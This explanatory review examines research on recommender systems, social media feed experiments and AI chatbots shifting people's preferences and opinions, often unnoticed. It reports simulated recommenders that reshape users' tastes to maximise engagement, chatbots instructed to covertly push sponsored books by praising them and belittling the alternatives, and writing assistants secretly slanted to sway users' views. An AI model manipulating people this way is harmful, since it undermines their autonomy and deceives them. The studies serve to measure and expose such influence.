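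score = engagement by current tastes + a × engagement by starting tastes + b × engagement by natural tastes

A recommender that leads people to love what they would once have disliked scores well when judged by their current tastes and badly when judged by their starting tastes. In the experiment, all three parts had equal weight.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, representing each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. All users began near 130°. Choices were more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could score higher by shifting users' tastes there. The users followed a theory from economics in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy. The table gives average scores from a version that used the users' true tastes for both training and scoring.

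| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement, with content that users would have found worthless by their starting tastes. The penalty kept users' tastes much closer to where they began. It also reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum.

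Nobody has access to true tastes in practice, so the researchers repeated the experiment with training on the forecasting network. The penalty still helped, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised system. But the network's estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The network ranked the two systems correctly but greatly overestimated the safety of the harmful one, so a company that used it to decide what is safe enough to release could be badly misled.

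Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. They also write that nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted influence occurs in practice.

### How small steps could add up

Researchers can learn a model of how tastes change from data, as Carroll and colleagues did, or borrow one from existing theory, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) borrow from research on opinion polarisation, and their model is simple enough to work through by hand.

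An arrow p of length one stands for the user's tastes, and another arrow v of length one stands for an item. The product p·v is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for indifference, and it is negative for dislike. Each time the user sees the item, their tastes change:

new p = p + η(p·v)v, rescaled to length one

The number η sets how impressionable the user is. People move towards items they already like and away from items they dislike.

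To follow the angle θ between tastes and item, split p into a part along v, which is cos θ, and a part at right angles to it, which is sin θ. The update multiplies the part along v by 1 + η and leaves the other part alone. The ratio of the two parts, tan θ, therefore shrinks by the same factor at every viewing:

tan θ after t viewings = (tan θ at the start) ÷ (1 + η)^t

Take η = 0.05 and a user who starts 60° away from the item, which is a mild liking.

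| Viewings | Angle from the item | Liking (p·v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0° | 0.50 |
| 10 | 46.8° | 0.69 |
| 20 | 33.1° | 0.84 |
| 30 | 21.8° | 0.93 |
| 40 | 13.8° | 0.97 |
| 50 | 8.6° | 0.99 |

Each viewing turns the user's tastes by at most about 1.4°, but fifty viewings turn a mild liking into a near-perfect match. This illustrates how small changes could add up unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that they do, because the value of η is made up and nobody knows how many degrees a person would notice or whether tastes behave like arrows.

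In the model, a recommender can also raise a user's ratings towards the maximum by repeatedly showing any one item the user likes even slightly. High ratings would then be weak evidence that the feed suited the tastes the user had when they signed up. Dean and Morgenstern instead propose choosing a mix of items whose effects on the user's tastes roughly cancel out, which keeps those tastes nearly constant if the catalogue is varied enough.

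Nothing in this model pulls people back towards their old tastes. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, compare models based on different psychological effects, including one that does. In their version of mere exposure, each viewing moves tastes a fixed fraction of the way towards the item. In hedonic adaptation, the tendency for feelings to return to a usual level, tastes move a fixed fraction of the way back to a baseline. When both operate and the item never changes, tastes settle in between:

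share of the distance moved = exposure rate ÷ (exposure rate + return rate)

If a user's preferences move toward a recommended item at a rate of 0.1 per step and return toward their starting point at a rate of 0.01, they settle 91% of the way to the item. If the two rates are equal, they settle halfway. If the recommender then stops showing the item, a return rate of 0.01 undoes half of the shift in about 69 steps.

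Other assumptions give different predictions. Curmei and colleagues also model a user who comes to like a type of content more when it turns out better than expected, and less when it disappoints. That user's tastes swing back and forth, and they note that this doesn't match any pattern they know of from psychology. They object to some earlier models in which interest in a topic grows without limit, and they criticize Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper for not showing that its theory of convenient tastes applies to recommenders. That criticism is fair, though Curmei and colleagues didn't test their own models on a working recommender either.

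One simulation gives reason for caution about using variety as a safeguard. Its recommender was built to keep pushing users further in whichever direction their tastes had just moved. Compared with a standard method, it produced higher engagement and more varied content consumption because it kept shifting users' tastes.

### When people want their tastes to change

People often want their tastes to change, though the shifts described so far have all looked harmful. They take courses on wine, ask friends for music they wouldn't find alone, and try to become the sort of person who reads poetry. A recommender that kept everyone's preferences fixed would prevent changes that people want.

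Ashton and Franklin answer with meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. Someone else may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. On this view, whether a shift is welcome depends on whether the user wants the new taste and accepts how it came about. Ashton and Franklin criticise Carroll and colleagues' "natural" shifts on these grounds. Random recommendations might never help the mushroom-hater, and a penalty for departing from random recommendations could prevent the change he wants.

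Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible goals for a system and find a problem with every one. A system that serves the user's starting tastes can trap the user in them, while one that serves the final tastes has an incentive to change those tastes first. The most cautious goal allows only changes that every version of the person, before and after, would accept. In the example of Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, this goal permits no change. They also point out that the same equations could describe Bob getting an education, so no formula based only on the numbers can tell the two apart.

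Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could warn users how a recommendation might change them, a little like a content warning on a film, and ask for their consent. But they concede that a recommender might then change users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to want. For example, a user who has slowly come to value being "well informed" may readily consent to another hour of content that provokes outrage. Users' answers also depend on how the question is worded.

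Preferences are hard to measure. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a model in which people don't know their own tastes in advance and learn them from what they consume. The company that selects and bundles the goods therefore affects what they can learn about their tastes. For example, someone who only sees horror films with their favourite actor can't easily tell whether they like horror. If their rating of horror later rises, their taste may have changed or they may have discovered a taste they already had, and their clicks would look the same in either case.

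### Tests with real people

Some recent work separates what people say they want from what they click on. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered ones did. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that lets people describe what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. Users' feeds contained more of the content they had asked for than feeds from another system did, and users spent a larger share of their watch time on it. Part of the increase in watch time is probably due to that content appearing more often. Someone may also want to see more woodworking videos without wanting to become a person who loves woodworking.

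There is less evidence that recommenders change users' tastes. *SimUSER* (2025) reports that 50 language-model agents, acting as users, tended to rate action and horror films higher after scrolling through more than 20 pages of only those genres. Because the users were simulated, the result may only show that language models can imitate the exposure effect.

In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a recommender predicted before each song whether the listener would like or dislike it. These predictions influenced how much people said they liked the songs, and a prediction of dislike lowered ratings more when people trusted the system. But a rating given straight after a song can't show whether the person's taste in music has changed.

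*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week randomised experiment at Netflix, with about a million users in each of eight groups. Each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, and less of the rest. The aim was to test a model in which recommendations make some titles more noticeable than others. Under this model, someone might watch a baking contest because it was at the top of the screen, without liking baking any more than before.

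Users may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically, and models users who ignore some recommendations to protect their existing tastes. This defence works only if users suspect that the feed is changing them, so it offers little protection against influence they don't notice.

So far, users' real behaviour can be explained without assuming that their tastes change. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, could account for the results of a field experiment with millions of Indian users by assuming fixed preferences. None of these studies compares a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one and measures what users want afterwards, so the strategies that Krueger, Kasirzadeh, Carroll and their colleagues found in simulation remain untested on people.

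## What have experiments on real feeds found?

Experiments on real platforms seem to contradict each other. In 2020, researchers switched off Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms for some users and found no change in their political attitudes. In 2023, another team had some users of X (formerly Twitter) switch on its ranking algorithm, and several of their political opinions moved to the right within seven weeks.

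The second team also had other X users switch the algorithm off, and their opinions didn't change either. So the different results may not mean that X is simply more persuasive than Facebook.

### Switching the algorithm off

For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Yet the researchers found no significant change in hostility towards the other party, disagreement over issues or political knowledge. In a Princeton University summary (2023), Guess said that algorithms strongly affect what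 people encounter on a platform, but that there was little evidence of an effect on their politics.

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. For example, seeing less incivility might soften people's views of the other party, while seeing more untrustworthy content might harden them.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested a narrower change by reducing how much 23,377 adult Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Those sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, and only a little came from the other side. After the election, while the feeds were still altered, the researchers found no measurable effect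 on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in these studies. It could not block the results, but it could change its algorithm while the studies were running. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against election misinformation during the study by Guess and colleagues. The ordinary feeds in the comparison therefore contained less misinformation than usual, which makes the null result weaker evidence about Facebook's normal algorithm.

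### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared two feeds that X already offered. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts a person followed, newest first. The "For you" tab showed an algorithm's selection, which included posts from other accounts. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users, aged 50 on average, to one tab or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 3,759 of the users had used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 1,206 had used the chronological one, so the team could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

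The first three columns of figures in the table describe the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. The last column gives the effect of switching the algorithm off for the other 3,759 people. Changes are in percentage points, and Gauthier and colleagues calculated them before rounding.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
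|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The first row shows an average score for how closely people's priorities matched issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows show shares of people. Only the four effects of switching on are statistically significant.

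Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% CI 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. That is a small shift, but on the question about Trump, it meant that roughly one more person in 18 considered the investigations unacceptable.

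The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one. The opinions that changed were about matters in the news that summer, and they changed mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views stayed about the same, but the sample is too small to compare the parties reliably.

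The algorithmic feed contained more liberal posts than conservative ones. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of it, against 14.6% of the chronological feed, and liberal posts made up 33.0%, against 32.0%. The two feeds differed more in the types of account they showed. News organisations' share of posts was 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, against 26.7% in the chronological feed, and political activists' share was 27.3%, against 21.5%.

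This experiment used random assignment and measured a change in opinion, but the article reports no test of awareness. Participants knew which tab they were using, but they might not have noticed that the algorithm favoured activists over newspapers or that their own views had shifted.

### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm on and turning it off had different effects because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them afterwards. If someone sees an activist's post in the "For you" tab and follows the activist, the activist's posts will still appear when they go back to the "Following" tab. Their chronological feed is then different from what it would have been if they had never used the algorithm.

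To test this, the researchers examined the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who had agreed to share their usernames. Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists. It had no significant effect on following liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching it off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

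A smaller group of participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each tab, whichever tab they were using. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had kept the chronological setting. There was no such difference before the experiment.

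This could explain the null result from Facebook and Instagram. The users in that study had spent a long time with the algorithm and had presumably followed some of the accounts it showed them. Switching it off for three months changed the order of their posts but left those accounts in place. Quitting Facebook removes them too, and deactivating it reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. A similar experiment in 2020 pointed to fewer votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

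New follows probably don't account for the whole shift in X users' opinions. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while the share without a positive view of Zelensky rose by 7.4. People who had switched the algorithm on were still using it when they answered the final survey, so the posts it selected could have influenced them directly. Because the researchers randomly assigned feeds rather than follows, they can't prove that the follows changed anyone's mind.

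People know when they follow an account, so they are aware of part of this process. The follows could also make an algorithm's influence last without the kind of preference shift that recommender simulations predict.

### What a null result can rule out

Another possible explanation is that the two groups of X users were different kinds of people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news than the others. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups similar in these respects and got much the same results. They acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both a person's choice of feed and their response to a new one.

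Chance is a less likely explanation. Switching the algorithm off moved the combined index by 0.017 SD, with a p-value of 0.453, which implies a standard error of about 0.023. A rough 95% confidence interval is therefore

0.017 ± 1.96 × 0.023, or about −0.03 to 0.06

If switching off undid the full effect of switching on, the result should have been near −0.12. The data rule out a reversal that large but are consistent with a small one.

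The same reasoning makes the Facebook results look less dramatic. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of the eight attitudes they measured. That would exclude a large effect of like-minded posts, but the study could have missed a real effect of 0.08 SD, or effects as small as some of those found on X.

The studies' findings are also more consistent than their headlines suggest. The teams led by Guess, Nyhan and Gauthier all measured affective polarisation, and none found an effect. The positive results on X were for opinions about current events, which may be easier to change than feelings about a party. The choice of questions can't fully explain the different results, though, because Gauthier and colleagues asked the same questions of the people who switched the algorithm off.

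Platforms also differ in how much political content they carry. Politics is a large part of the conversation on X, while the median Facebook user in 2020 got about 7% of their content from posts Facebook classified as political. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of experts' comments, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that an algorithm tuned for engagement amplifies whatever political content is already prominent. The same kind of ranking might therefore move people to the left in another country or on another platform. On this view, the shift on X was a by-product of competition for attention and needn't reflect a political aim.

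Experiments can also miss an effect if some people ignore their assigned feed, because the two groups then see more similar posts. In the X experiment, about 85% of participants reported sticking to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension confirmed this for 89% of the people who used it. Gauthier and colleagues found very similar results when they estimated effects only for people who complied, so compliance was not a serious problem.

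Finally, all these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a platform changed its algorithm for all its users, politicians and influencers might write different posts to suit it. So a null result in these experiments can't rule out an effect that works through what people choose to post.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Experiments that change a whole algorithm alter many things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted one type of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the final version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 1,256 adult X users in the United States, all Democrats or Republicans, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds.

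A language model scored each political post for eight hostile attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and dislike of the other party's supporters. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention. For the first three days, the extension left all feeds unaltered. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

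After a week, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. But opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which is reassuring.

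The extension also placed short surveys among the posts. On a 100-point scale, people shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger than their control group, and people shown more hostile posts reported about 5 points more than theirs. These differences in emotion had disappeared by the time people took the survey after the experiment.

To check whether people had noticed the changes to their feeds, Piccardi and colleagues asked everyone after the experiment whether the extension had affected their experience on X in any way, and 74.2% said they hadn't noticed any effect. The control groups gave almost the same answers as the people whose feeds had been altered. Among people shown fewer hostile posts, 73.4% said they hadn't noticed any effect, compared with 76.4% of their control group. Among people shown more hostile posts, the figures were 72.9% and 73.7%. A program used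 to predict from the written answers whether a person's feed had been altered did about as well as chance.

This is the best evidence from a real feed that people can respond to a change in ranking without noticing it. It covers one week and comes from adults who knew they were in an experiment. The question was about their experience on X rather than their opinions, so the answers don't show whether they noticed becoming warmer or colder towards the other party.

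Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move, so their experiment doesn't show whether ordinary algorithms promote hostility. Other work suggests they do. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how individual tweets made them feel about each political side. Tweets picked by the engagement-based algorithm tended to make users feel better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. These were immediate reactions and may not have lasted.

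In an eight-week experiment, researchers built three feeds for 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms (Northwestern University, 2026). People with a chronological feed, or one designed to vary how extreme the posts were, saw less contentious content than people with an engagement-based feed, and still enjoyed the platform. These results cover what people saw and how they liked it, but don't show that anyone's views changed.

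### Six months instead of one week

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested changes to feeds for longer and on several platforms at once. Their browser extension altered what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. It randomly gave each person either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. One added news from trustworthy sources, and another moved constructive posts up and insulting or outraged ones down.

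Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties. The two alternatives just described had the largest effects, 0.044 and 0.042 SD, and only these two effects were statistically significant individually. The researchers found no effect on well-being, political knowledge or support for political violence.

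An effect of 0.027 SD is tiny, less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out. Stray and colleagues compare it with the growth of affective polarisation in the United States, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. At that rate, a reduction of 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of growth.

The researchers also think a platform could achieve more than their extension did, because the extension worked only on computers. Some participants did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer, so they would have seen the usual ranking the rest of the time. However, only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts had skewed the comparison.

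The result is also some evidence against undetected accumulation. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, fewer hostile posts changed people's feelings by about 0.3 degrees a day for a week. At that rate, without fading, the change would reach 30 degrees after 100 days. People in the longer experiment had altered feeds for more than three months before the final survey, and their feelings moved by only 1.5 degrees. The two teams used different rankings and slightly different measures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that the effect levels off early instead of growing steadily. Stray and colleagues also suspect that people had finished adjusting by the end.

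It is less clear here whether people noticed. Stray and colleagues describe their participants as blinded, meaning they didn't know which ranking they had. Participants with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the version that added news and one that added posts contradicting political stereotypes. So some people may have sensed that their feeds had become less pleasant, but that doesn't mean they knew a new ranking had made them a little less hostile to the other party.

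### A single sitting on YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 people, in which politically slanted video recommendations had little effect on people's opinions about policy. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave some people slanted recommendations and others balanced ones. They were testing a version of a common worry, that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step towards more extreme videos.

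The experiments have a proper comparison group and measure opinions directly. But they can't show what happens to someone who watches recommended videos every evening for a year, and viewers may behave differently on an unfamiliar site than on one they normally use. If their opinions hardly changed, there is also little point in asking whether they noticed an influence.

### Two earlier experiments

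For one week in 2012, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts by friends from the feeds of randomly chosen users. This notorious study of "emotional contagion", which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014, covered 689,003 people. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite.

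The largest effect was about 0.02 SD, or roughly one word in a thousand. The researchers could detect it only because the sample was so large. They measured words rather than feelings, and a person may write more gloomily to match their friends without feeling sadder.

Facebook never asked these users whether they had noticed anything. They didn't know they were in an experiment, and the lack of informed consent caused a public outcry. The experiment is also one of the few on feeds that may have included adolescents, since Facebook accepted members from the age of 13 and drew its sample from people who used the site in English. The published results don't separate adolescents from adults.

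Epstein and Robertson did ask about awareness in their 2015 experiments on search rankings. Across five experiments, 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India used a mock search engine to read about election candidates. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, while others saw pages favouring a rival there.

Epstein and Robertson report that biased search rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. This is a relative increase, so if 50 people out of 100 supported a candidate before searching, a 20% shift would raise that to 60. The effect is far larger than any researchers have found with social media feeds. But the conditions favoured a large effect, because the voters were undecided, the American participants were choosing between Australian politicians they knew little about, and everyone answered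 straight after reading.

Some participants noticed that the results were biased. The researchers then disguised the bias by moving a page that favoured the other candidate up among the top results. When the disguise was strong enough, nobody showed awareness of the bias, but the rankings still shifted votes. People could see every item and still overlook the effect of its position, as with the row of stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's survey.

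## Can a chatbot shift choices and opinions without the user noticing?

A search engine can put one item above another, but a chatbot also writes the description of each item. Salvi and colleagues tested how much that adds to its influence on what people choose. In early 2026, they asked 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books to browse a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and pick one to receive afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so readers who weren't steered would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

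The researchers compared five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. In the table, the detection score measures how well readers spotted the promoted books. The last column shows how many fewer readers kept their book, rather than taking a dollar, once they knew what the experiment was about.

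| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
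| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Readers chose sponsored books about as often with the neutral chatbot as with the search page. The rate rose sharply only when the researchers told the model to sell those books. The five models were about equally persuasive, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product. An earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), found that a chatbot could steer a choice between two products.

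To see how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues compared the descriptions of sponsored and other books within each chat. The models almost always described sponsored books with superlatives or emotional language, and tied them to the reader's tastes far more often than they did other books. They tended to give other books a caveat or a flat description that offered no reason to read them. They rarely made outright false claims.

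Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model criticized the alternatives or said little about them. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices. But the tactics could help explain why so few readers noticed the persuasion. Readers can easily see enthusiasm for one book, but if they don't know the other books, they can't tell what the chatbot left out about them.

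### Counting the readers who noticed

The detection score is the average share of the books readers named as favoured that really were sponsored. Anyone who sensed no bias scored zero. For the chatbot with instructions to persuade, the arithmetic is

22.3% sensed bias × 80.1% of their identifications were right = 17.9%

So the score is low mainly because most people noticed nothing. Those who did notice usually knew which books the chatbot was pushing.

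On the search page, the score was 2.9%, and 24.4% of identifications were right, which is close to chance. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that about 12% of readers reported bias there, compared with 14.6% with the chatbot that hid its sales pitch. Readers were therefore hardly more likely to report bias when a chatbot was covertly selling to them than when they used a search page whose ranking barely affected their choices. Some of the 14.6% had noticed real bias, though, because 68% of their identifications were right.

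The score is harder to interpret for the version with labels, where it reached only 35.1% even though every promoted book was marked "Sponsored". Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some readers may also have thought that openly labelled advertising doesn't count as bias, in which case the score understates how much they knew.

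### Hiding the pitch made it weaker

When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the detection score roughly halved, but the share of readers choosing a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%. The models had made less use of the tactics that seemed to work. They appealed to readers' tastes about half as often and described the other books more fully. Together with changes in wording, such as the length of descriptions, these differences statistically account for over 90% of the drop.

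This raises the question of which chatbot influenced more people without their noticing. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one with plain instructions to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points, and the one that also hid its intent raised them by 13.9. Suppose that readers who sensed bias were as easy to sway as those who didn't. The number swayed without noticing would then be

plain instructions: 34.4 × (1 − 0.223) ≈ 27 readers in 100

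hidden intent: 13.9 × (1 − 0.146) ≈ 12 readers in 100

The assumption is a guess, but even if every reader who sensed bias had been swayed, the plain sales pitch would still have swayed about 12 in 100 readers without their noticing. A shop would therefore gain little from telling its chatbot to be subtle, unless the readers who noticed the bias shopped elsewhere.

Salvi and colleagues also tested how much readers cared about their choice by letting them swap the book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But most readers preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so it's at least as likely that many of them didn't mind much which book they got.

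The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three versions with persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. Most still wanted the book after learning about the influence. The drop was just as large among readers who had already seen a warning and labels, which suggests that they learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

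### Opinions that arrive as writing suggestions

A language model can also influence people without recommending anything or arguing with them. Many email programs and word processors suggest how to finish a sentence. If the suggestions favour one side of an issue, that side becomes easier to argue for, and the writer may come to agree with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, named this "latent persuasion".

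Researchers asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word with the tab key or keep typing. For one group, hidden instructions made GPT-3 suggest text arguing that social media is good for society. For another, they made it suggest text arguing that social media is bad.

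People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in a given sentence. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The positive assistant shifted answers by 0.22 SD, and the negative one by 0.19 SD the other way. Those shifts are larger than the 0.12 SD that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks of X's algorithm, but people in this study answered within minutes of writing, and some of the effect may have worn off by the next day.

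Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only about one in nine whole from its suggestions. Those who rushed wrote posts that leaned further towards the assistant's side, but people who spent four to six minutes writing were still clearly affected.

Few people recognised the slant. Among those whose views the assistant supported, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. At most about a third of either group thought that it had influenced their argument. The question about balance is a weaker test of awareness than the one in the bookshop, because a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. The study also had no group with a neutral assistant, so it is unknown how many people would have called neutral suggestions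 unbalanced.

At the end, Jakesch and colleagues also asked people what they had thought about social media before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about the same, but their recollections differed by 0.14 SD in the direction of the suggestions. Students in the 1973 busing experiment misremembered their old opinions in a similar way, though by much more.

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. It included two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions in favour of testing, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote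 unaided (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. So new information can't explain the whole effect, and something about writing alongside the suggestions must have added to it. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Those people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may differ from the rest in other ways, but their shift makes it unlikely that people changed their minds only to match words they had accepted.

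In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who got slanted suggestions from an AI assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group didn't shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Most also disagreed that it had influenced them.

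### Why the writers felt in control

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for an explanation by interviewing 19 people as they watched a replay of their writing session. Writers normally think of a point and then look for words. In these sessions, an AI assistant offered a suggestion about two seconds after the writer stopped typing, often before they had decided what to say next. They then spent their time deciding whether they agreed with it. If they did, they often built on the idea, even when they typed the words themselves.

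The researchers also analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that topics raised in the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even when they excluded text that people had accepted directly. Part of this link could come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continues whatever they have started, but the finding fits what people described in the interviews.

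The writers felt fully in control because they could reject or edit anything. They did control each sentence, but they had much less control over which ideas came up, and they couldn't see from the replay what essay they would have written alone.

This account leaves open why opinions change afterwards. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or work out what they think from what they wrote. The arguments they have just considered may also come to mind more easily. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to tell such explanations apart.

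### When a warning helps

In the second autocomplete experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. The researchers had expected the warning to work, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

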